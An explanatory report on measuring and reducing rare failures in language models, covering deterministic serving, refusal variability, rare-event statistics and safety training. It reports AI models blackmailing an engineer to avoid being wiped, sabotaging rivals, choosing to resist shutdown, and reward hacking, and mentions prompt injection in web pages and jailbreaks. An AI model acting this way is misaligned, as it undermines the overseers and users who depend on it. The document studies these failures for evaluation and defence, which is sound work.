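Operators who run their own models can now make outputs repeatable by turning on a deterministic mode, which is available in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving open models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and warns that it may slow the server. It recommends the mode for debugging, testing and reinforcement learning, a form of training that works better when the trained model and the serving software compute the same probabilities.

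Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define precisely what such a mode should achieve. Their definition assumes that the model and everything about the installation that affects the numbers stay fixed. The system is then deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator produce exactly the same logits and tokens at every position that both reach, whatever else the server is doing.

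By this standard, the existing deterministic modes are good but incomplete. Qin and colleagues varied the batch, how the server split the prompt and how it reused stored results, then compared the logits bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, the deterministic modes of the two programs matched in between 209 and 447 of the 784, depending on the settings. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of models on which its developers have verified the feature, so an operator should check that list before relying on the mode. Even when the last digit of a logit differs, the wording of the answer may stay the same.

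Qin and colleagues wrote a serving program, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to show that it meets the definition. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes that some components, including the compiler, work correctly, but it provides a kind of guarantee that testing alone cannot.

The main obstacle to repeatable serving has been the loss of speed. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% in the amount of text a server can produce. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a deterministic answer can cut the output of its whole batch by 56%, which may be why operators have mostly kept deterministic modes for debugging and verification. Xin and colleagues found in November 2026 that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving, with the worst figures coming from overloaded servers.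 Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it keeps the fast operations and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch. If others adopt this approach, lost speed will no longer be much of a reason to avoid repeatable serving.

### Web pages, tools and unannounced changes

All of this assumes that the model receives the same text each time. In a system with tools, the text often changes even if the user types the same words. Suppose someone asks an assistant on Monday and again on Friday whether a ferry is running. The assistant searches the web both times, but by Friday the ferry company has changed its timetable. The model now has a different prompt, so even a deterministic server could correctly give a different answer. It could also give a dangerous answer if someone has hidden an instruction in the page since Monday.

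Testers can save the search results and give the model the same ones next time. This works well for a question that needs one search, but less well for an agent that takes forty steps, because a single different token at step three may lead it to run a search for which the tester has no saved results.

Providers also change the models themselves. Joshi and colleagues warn that a company may put a new version behind an old name without telling customers. OpenAI has supplied a "fingerprint" with its answers to help customers notice changes to its system. Some providers offer pinned names, which always refer to one fixed version. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study were not pinned, so anyone who repeats the study may test different versions.

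A system can change while its model stays the same. For example, OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its sycophancy, so the model answered the same question under different instructions before and after the change.

Filters are even harder for an outsider to track. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models (99.8%) carried the same reason code, a general reference to safety policy. The paper concludes that these refusals probably came from the service around the model rather than from the model's reasoning about each case. If so, Anthropic could change which biologists get an answer by adjusting a filter, and a customer who had pinned the model would see different results without knowing why.

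### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Larsen's study of refusals, which first appeared in December 2025, makes it possible to separate some of these causes. The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. Larsen divided the twenty runs of each prompt into five seeds at each of four temperatures, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the answers. This table shows the percentage of prompts whose five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label:

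| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 17 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 19.4 |

Most of the variation therefore comes from deliberate sampling, and an operator can remove it by lowering the temperature to zero. The 7.8% that remains at temperature zero is harder to explain, because the software then makes no random draws for the seed to affect.

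Larsen compared the texts and found that Llama's five answers were identical, letter for letter, for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5's were identical for only 17.6%. The runs used vLLM in batches of 32 without any deterministic setting, so the most likely cause is the rounding that Thinking Machines Lab describes. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost equally likely as the first word, a tiny difference in rounding can turn a refusal into compliance.

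The labels were also unreliable, because the judge ran at a temperature of 1 and could label the same text differently each time. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. The judge therefore caused at least nine of that model's 81 apparent changes at a temperature of zero. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81. Llama gave five identical answers to each of 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to only one. Llama's 5.1% is probably the better estimate of how often rounding alone changed the outcome. Larsen could not run this check for the other two models.

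Many safety tests run each prompt only once. Larsen ran each prompt on Llama five times at each of four temperatures, then checked how often a single run agreed with the majority at the same temperature. A single run agreed for 98.7% of prompts at a temperature of zero and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. When Larsen pooled all twenty runs, agreement was 92.5%.

These percentages are somewhat inflated, because the single run is one of the runs used to determine the majority. They are also a poor measure of danger. A prompt that produces three refusals and two sets of instructions counts as a refusal, and a single run that refuses counts as correct, even though someone who asked a few times would probably get the instructions.

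The study also tested only small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and only plain requests without jailbreaks. Its five seeds are too few to reveal rare changes. Jordan's 399 mixed refusals are good evidence that leading models vary too, but we can't infer from them how often those models vary on harmful requests, because Jordan left such requests out of the repeats.

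### What determinism would and would not buy

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant promises a £4,000 refund to a customer who asked about a lamp. If the system is deterministic, an engineer can resend the logged conversation, get the same promise, then change the system prompt and see whether the promise disappears. Without determinism, the second attempt may produce a sensible answer only because the server was busier. Determinism would also let an outside auditor with the same model and set-up rerun the conversation to check that the company's record is genuine.

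Making a model deterministic would not improve its answers. Qin and colleagues note that their definition of determinism does not require correct outputs. A system that answered every question with the recipe for a nerve agent would still count as deterministic.

Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism can hide danger. In the three-word example, a tester who uses a temperature of zero sees only "Sorry" and records a pass, although sampling would produce "Sure" 2% of the time. Wording the prompt slightly differently might make "Sure" more likely than "Sorry", and every answer at temperature zero would then begin by complying. An attacker who found that wording could rely on it, whereas with sampling it might fail half the time.

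This is a strong argument against testing one answer at a temperature of zero, but a weaker one against deterministic serving. Joshi and colleagues tend to conflate the two, but vLLM's own example of its deterministic mode uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. A tester could run the same prompt with a thousand seeds, see how the answers vary and still reproduce any one of them exactly. The tester would still need statistics to judge how much a thousand clean answers prove.

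Repeating a test with more seeds would not show how a model responds to a prompt that the tester never tried. Weidener and colleagues gave five models 36 of their biology prompts under four alternative system prompts. For the same questions, the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three moved by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. An operator who tested one of these three models and then tidied up the system prompt could end up with a product that refuses at a very different rate.

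Rewording does not always change answers this much. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models to choose between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 units of game currency or nothing. They recorded the sure payment at which each model switched. Rewording the question or swapping the order of the options hardly changed this amount for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they tend to calculate the average payoff and take the larger amount, but most requests can't be answered with a formula like this.

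Claude Opus 5's choices reflected other considerations and were less consistent. Its switching point had a standard deviation of 0.3 units across repeats of the same prompt. Swapping the order of the two options moved the point by about 1 unit, and showing all the sure payments together instead of one at a time moved it by about 1.5. Deterministic serving would have removed the variation between repeats but not the shifts caused by changing the prompt.

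## What a finite number of tests can show about rare failures

### The limit after a clean test

Suppose a tester sends 3,000 requests to the furniture shop's assistant, and none of the answers promises a refund that the shop does not owe. The assistant may still make such promises, because a rare failure can easily be absent from 3,000 answers. But the tester can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

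Let p be the probability that one request produces the failure. One request goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent requests all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean test would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

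p ≈ 3 / n.

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication cannot rule out a rate of 3%.

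For the shop, 3,000 clean answers put an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of false promises. At that rate, an assistant that handled 10 million requests would make 10,000 false promises, but the test result is also consistent with zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million clean answers, and even that rate would allow ten false promises across the same 10 million requests. If one of the 3,000 answers is a failure, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

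The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not how likely the bound is to be correct for a particular model. If twenty shops each tested an assistant whose true failure rate was exactly 0.1%, about one would see no failures by chance.

### Repeated attempts

The same arithmetic helps anyone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

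1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 10% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. In the three-word example, where "Sure" has a probability of 0.02, someone who asks 35 times has a better than even chance of seeing an answer that starts to comply.

An average failure rate also doesn't show how the failures are spread across requests. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every request fails one time in a thousand, so anyone who retries enough will probably get a failure. It could also mean that one request in a thousand fails every time and the rest never do. Retrying would then not help most people, but anyone who found a request that fails could use it whenever they wanted. The refusals that flip between runs suggest that real models fall somewhere in between.

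### Dependent trials, different users and bad graders

The 3/n limit assumes that the trials are independent. Sending the same prompt with the same seed 3,000 times to a deterministic server counts as only one trial. Thirty paraphrases of each of 100 questions count as more than 100 independent trials but probably far fewer than 3,000, because a model that handles one paraphrase well is likely to handle the next one too.

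Dependence can also make a system riskier in use than its tests suggest. Suppose a filter is down one day in 100, and an attack has to get past it twice. When the filter is down for the first pass, it is usually still down for the second, so the attack works about one time in 100, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if the passes were independent. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, construct a similar example, in which testing each step separately gives the right rate for each step but a badly wrong one for the whole.

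The test requests must also come from the same distribution as the real ones. If 2% of the shop's customers write in Welsh and the assistant makes a false promise in 5% of its answers to them, those answers alone produce an overall failure rate of 0.1%, and a tester who writes only in English will never see these failures. A difference between test requests and real ones is called distribution shift.

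Developers can reduce this problem by testing on requests that resemble real ones. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour will be in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that this method loses resolution once events become rare enough. Realistic requests make the sample more representative, but the tester still needs about 3 million of them to support a rate of one in a million.

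Finally, each answer has to be graded as a failure or not, and with millions of answers the grader is usually another model or a list of keywords. If the grader recognises only 80% of failures, the limit after a clean test rises only slightly, from 3/n to 3.75/n. A grader that never recognises a certain kind of failure is much worse, because the test then gives no information about that kind.

False alarms become a problem as failures get rarer. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In a test of 3 million answers, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms, while a failure that occurs once in a million answers will appear about three times. Someone then has to read about 3,000 flagged answers to find about three real failures.

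In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) used a keyword grader to test a small Llama model. They asked the model for Python packages that would help them hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three names. One was Scapy, a networking library with many legitimate uses. An answer that warned the user that hacking was illegal, then mentioned Scapy for general network tasks, counted as harmful. An answer that recommended only a tool not on the list would have counted as harmless. Models used as graders can also be inconsistent, as the judge in Larsen's study was.

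### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers of safety-critical software reached this limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

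They ask what an engineer can conclude after running a program for t₀ hours without a failure. If the failure rate is constant and the engineer has no other knowledge of the program, it will run for at least t more hours without a failure with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After the program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. An engineer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which takes about 114,000 years.

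Other evidence provides only limited help. If a company has used the same method for n earlier products and all of them met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, assuming the new product closely resembles the old ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to rebuild confidence after each repair. Language model developers face the same difficulty with every update, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

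Language model testers have the advantage of being able to run many copies at once, so a large company could collect three million short answers. But the models get far more use than any airliner. Deployed models handle billions of queries a day, and if one model answers a billion a day, a failure that happens once a day has a rate of one in a billion. Ruling out that rate would take 3 billion answers with no failures, checked by a grader that made almost no mistakes.

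### Forecasting from near misses

Reporting only that a model refused every request in a test discards information, because it treats all refusals alike. A model might refuse two requests, but have a 1% chance of complying with the first if asked again and a one-in-a-billion chance of complying with the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use this difference to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

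The researchers first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. They can do this directly by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can instead multiply the probabilities that the model already calculates for the sentence's tokens. This takes much less computation and works even when the result is far too small for sampling to detect.

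They then turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p).

The inner part, −log p, is large when p is tiny and shrinks towards zero as p approaches one. Taking the logarithm again and flipping the sign gives a number that rises with p and can take any value. A forecaster can therefore extend a line through the scores as far as necessary without predicting a probability above one.

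Next, the researchers keep the ten highest scores. With 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 0.1% and the tenth highest marks the top 1%. They plot the logarithm of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line by least squares. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to the top 0.001% and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three families of distributions. For one family, the Gumbel, the plot becomes a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this family. They justify this partly by analogy with the regular way a model's average error falls during training, but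 the success of their forecasts is a better argument for it.

A straight line in the scores means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of queries start at p = 0.001 and the top 0.1% at p = 0.01. Then −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a reduction of one third, and continues like this:

| Riskiest queries | −log p at the cut-off | p at the cut-off |
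|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| Top 0.001% | 2.05 | 0.13 |

The developer could have measured the first two rows with 1,000 queries. If the tester had sampled only one answer to each, the ten riskiest queries would have produced a failure about 3% of the time, so the test would probably have shown no failures. The forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that fails about one time in eight.

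### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, which had not been trained to behave as assistants, were to answer with a particular harmful sentence. Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to produce that sentence.

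For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all of the scores and read the extremes from that, which they call the log-normal method. This table gives the average error of each method in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
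| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in use | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row used the probability of a keyword from the sentence, because the full sentence was usually too unlikely to cross any useful threshold.

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is poor. But 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, so a minority that missed by several powers of ten raised the average a lot. More data reduced the average error, from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal method hardly improved, because its bell curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, and adding more of those gives little information about the extremes.

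The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight-line method underestimated the risk of the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so the straight-line method tends to err on the side of caution.

A forecast for one exact sentence misses the many other ways a model could word the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers to each query and searching them for a keyword. Here the average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. However, the keyword search was crude. The keyword for chlorine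 gas was "bleach", so a warning to keep bleach away from other cleaning products would have counted as dangerous help.

The researchers also tested the method on ordinary use. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales, then measured how often each prompt led the model to choose a bad option, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecasts. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

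These results are good evidence that the riskiest queries follow a regular pattern over the range the researchers could check, which was at most a few thousand times the size of the test. Predicting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line drawn through ten points by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but lacked the resources to test it, and all their models date from 2024. The 3/n limit requires no assumption about the shape of the line, but it gives no warning of a failure too rare to appear in the test.

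The main practical difficulty is the number of samples needed. Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by counting takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number by sampling from a version of the model that they have made unsafe, then correcting for the difference. They applied the method to 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases of each, and used extreme value theory on the 30% of queries they had measured to forecast the worst of the 70% they had set aside. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) goes further by training agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast from a small set of tasks.

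### Probabilities too small to sample

The correction that Angell and colleagues use comes from a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a model misbehaves mostly when a prompt contains a certain odd word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester who samples ordinary prompts will almost never see it. So the tester puts the word into 500 of 1,000 prompts, and the model misbehaves on 400 of those 500. The word is now 500,000 times as common as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate in real use is 400/1,000 divided by 500,000, or eight in ten million.

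In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested how well such methods work when the right answer is known. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. Each method had to estimate the probability that a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to find tokens for which the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Then they gave each method only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once as the top prediction in ordinary sampling.

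Two of the methods used importance sampling, guided by the model's internal calculations, to search for prompts that make the token more likely. Another method, which needed no search, split the model's internal state on each prompt into two parts. It treated the parts as independent and recombined them in every possible way, which turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counted how many of these would produce the token.

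Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method and then ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that do not search, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input thoroughly. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but we can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

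When the search fails, the estimate is zero, which can look reassuring. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, and a tester can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample. On the same small models, this method was usually more accurate than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to estimate too high. A company checking for catastrophic failures might therefore reasonably prefer recombination, even though it is usually less accurate.

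None of this is close to working on a full system. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens at a temperature of zero, and a developer who feared one token could filter it out. The behaviours that worry developers involve long answers or many actions by an agent. The work does show that a tester who can look inside a model may be able to estimate probabilities far below 3/n.

### Statistical certificates

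Several groups have tried to turn test results into certificates, which are statements that the failure rate is below a given value, with a given confidence. The simplest example is the 3/n limit, or rule of three. A certificate's usefulness depends heavily on how its limit is calculated. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a scheme for regulators, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result that gives very cautious limits. After n trials without a failure, it gives a 95% upper limit of about √(3/(2n)). For 3,000 trials that is 2.2%, compared with 0.1% from the rule of three, and certifying 0.1% this way would take 1.5 million trials. The paper acknowledges that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough, and warns regulators that some certified models will exceed the limit.

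A developer who tests twenty versions of a system and releases whichever one passes runs a higher risk of approving a bad one, because one of twenty bad versions may well pass by luck. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies models together with their safety filters, corrects for the number of configurations tested.

The certified range for a model's share of safe answers to a single prompt is often too wide to be reassuring. *Lumos* (2025) tested two small models with 50 random jailbreaks per prompt, which is enough to show that a model is unsafe but not that it is very safe. For one prompt, the range for Llama 3.2 3B was 4% to 95%. The best range for Qwen3 4B was 79% to 100%, which still leaves room for about one unsafe answer in five. For three other prompts, Qwen's range was 0% to 21%, which is precise enough to reject the model for those requests.

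Nazeri and colleagues instead prove that a failure rate is not zero. Their method explores the possible answers to one prompt as a branching tree. If the model begins its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.02 and then continues harmfully with probability 0.1, the failure rate on that prompt is at least 0.002, whatever the rest of the tree contains. The program searches the branches that look most dangerous and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. As long as the grader identifies harmful answers correctly, a poor search makes this lower bound less useful but not wrong.

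For the Wi-Fi prompt at a temperature of 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers within a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for a few dozen short replies. That result put an upper limit of 9% on the rate of harmful answers, and the search proved that the rate was at least four in 100 million. The true rate could be anywhere between the two. Because the grader checks for keywords, the proof shows only that the model can mention one of three packages.

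*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) expresses risk as the number of answers sampled before the first unsafe one. Its method gives a lower limit on this number for each prompt, with a guarantee about how often the limit holds. This measure suits a service that lets people retry a prompt.

A dangerous task may have several stages, and if an agent fails an early one, the test doesn't show whether it could complete the later ones. Evaluators therefore often start the agent at the beginning of each stage and see whether it can complete that stage. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every stage of a four-stage task.

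Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used this record to calculate how many attempts at individual stages an agent could make while its chance of completing the whole task stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The second limit is lower because an agent that keeps its progress can retry the stage where it is stuck, rather than needing four successes in a row. Many agents save files as they go, so the lower limit will often be the relevant one.

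These numbers depend on assumptions that the tests do not check. The states evaluators prepare must be at least as favourable to the agent as those it would reach on its own, the agent must have no way to skip a stage, and it must not get better with practice. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier evidence that estimates from separate stages can be too low.

### Changing requests and unnamed behaviours

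These methods all describe a fixed set or distribution of requests, but users' requests change. In the worked example, only one query in 100,000 had an elicitation probability of 0.13. If somebody posts that query on a forum and ten people copy it, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them gets the harmful answer, even though the model has not changed and the forecast was correct for the requests it covered. Jones and colleagues chose to study attackers who do not adapt to the model, and they acknowledge that real attackers may. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would let a developer notice a change in requests, but only after it had begun.

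The methods also work only for behaviours that someone has already named. To calculate an elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues need a rule that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest, for example, that a tester could define "writes buggy code" by asking a second model whether the code contains any bugs. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so it had no elicitation probabilities from which to make a forecast. A tester who keeps 3 million old answers can grade them again once somebody thinks of a new behaviour to look for, but that may well happen only after a customer complains.

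## Training unwanted behaviours away case by case

Suppose the furniture shop collects 1,000 conversations in which customers pressed its assistant for refunds the shop did not owe. Staff write a correct answer for each. They train the model on 800 and keep the other 200 for testing. Before training, the assistant makes a false promise in 30% of the test conversations, and afterwards in 1%.

The 200 test conversations come from the same collection as the 800, so the result is good evidence only about conversations like these. The model may have learned to promise only what the shop owes, or it may have learned to avoid the word "refund", and the test score would be the same either way. If it learned to avoid the word, it could still promise a free replacement sofa or turn away a customer who is owed money.

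### How one example changes a model

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies requests with good answers and a program makes those answers more likely. At each token, the program measures the model's error as −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the program could adjust the logits directly, the change that reduces this error fastest would be

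Δz_i = η (y_i − p_i),

where y_i is 1 for the right token and 0 for every other, and η sets the size of the step. In the three-word example, where "Sorry" is the right token, a step with η = 1 raises its logit by 0.10. It lowers the logit of "Unfortunately" by 0.08 and that of "Sure" by 0.02. The probability of "Sure" falls from 2% to about 1.8%. More steps shrink it further but never to zero, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token a positive share.

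Training changes the model's parameters, and the model uses the same parameters to compute the logits for every other request. Training on conversations about refunds therefore also changes answers about tax and poetry, by amounts that nobody can tell by reading the training examples. Developers want some of these changes to carry over to other conversations, because otherwise training would fix only the exact conversations it used.

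In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from example answers. A grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The result depends on what the grader has access to and what it rewards.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model acting as an agent learns from company emails that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude.

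They think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats with users, without tools. When the model faced a dilemma while acting as an agent, it relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes many science fiction stories about AIs that behave badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

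The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on scenarios with the same structure as the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them. In one, an agent that checks fishing boats for propeller damage is competing with another system for all the repairs in the region, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the other system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation.

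This had surprisingly little effect. In many of the transcripts, the assistant did its work without considering why sabotage would be wrong. To get better transcripts, the researchers generated the answers with an extra paragraph in the system prompt that described an assistant that opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. They deleted the paragraph before training, so the model learned to answer that way without the instruction.

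The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which offered the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
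| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour in other situations. A developer who looked only at these tests would miss this and think the fourth row had solved the problem. Anthropic has released two models trained on such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

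Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky for this reason. The blackmail test was useful because it revealed a wider fault, and the training stopped the blackmail but left most of that fault in place. The researchers still think it is sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one known jailbreak.

### Teaching the reasons

The last row of the table comes from different data, in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one conversation, a security engineer at a power grid wants to let automatic defences do more without human approval, because attackers move faster than the staff can. Claude declines to pick a threshold. It asks what caused an earlier automatic shutdown that cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the software act without approval only on steps that are easy to reverse.

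This training did as well on the tests as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the audit. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

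Even this data targeted a known problem. The researchers first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The result shows that training can change behaviour in situations nobody listed, but it is weaker evidence that training can prevent kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

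Other data had less to do with the tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories were about ordinary situations, such as a difficult conversation. In one experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. They also added descriptions of tools to the harmful chat requests used in safety training. The tools were of no use for the requests, but scores on the dilemmas improved faster, perhaps because the training looked more like an agent's work.

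Kutasov and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why these methods work. They also say that Claude Opus 4.5's perfect score on the blackmail tests does not guarantee good behaviour in other situations.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing from inside the same company, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts can be reconciled because Kutasov and colleagues chose to write about techniques that had generalised unusually well, whereas Lindsey was describing such efforts in general. Some of the earlier results also fit Lindsey's judgement. After training on the constitution, models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they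 themselves believe.

### Penalising what the model writes

Training can also make a behaviour harder to see without making it rarer. The reasoning a model writes before its answer often reveals a plan to cheat. In reinforcement learning, cheating is usually reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that gets round a test.

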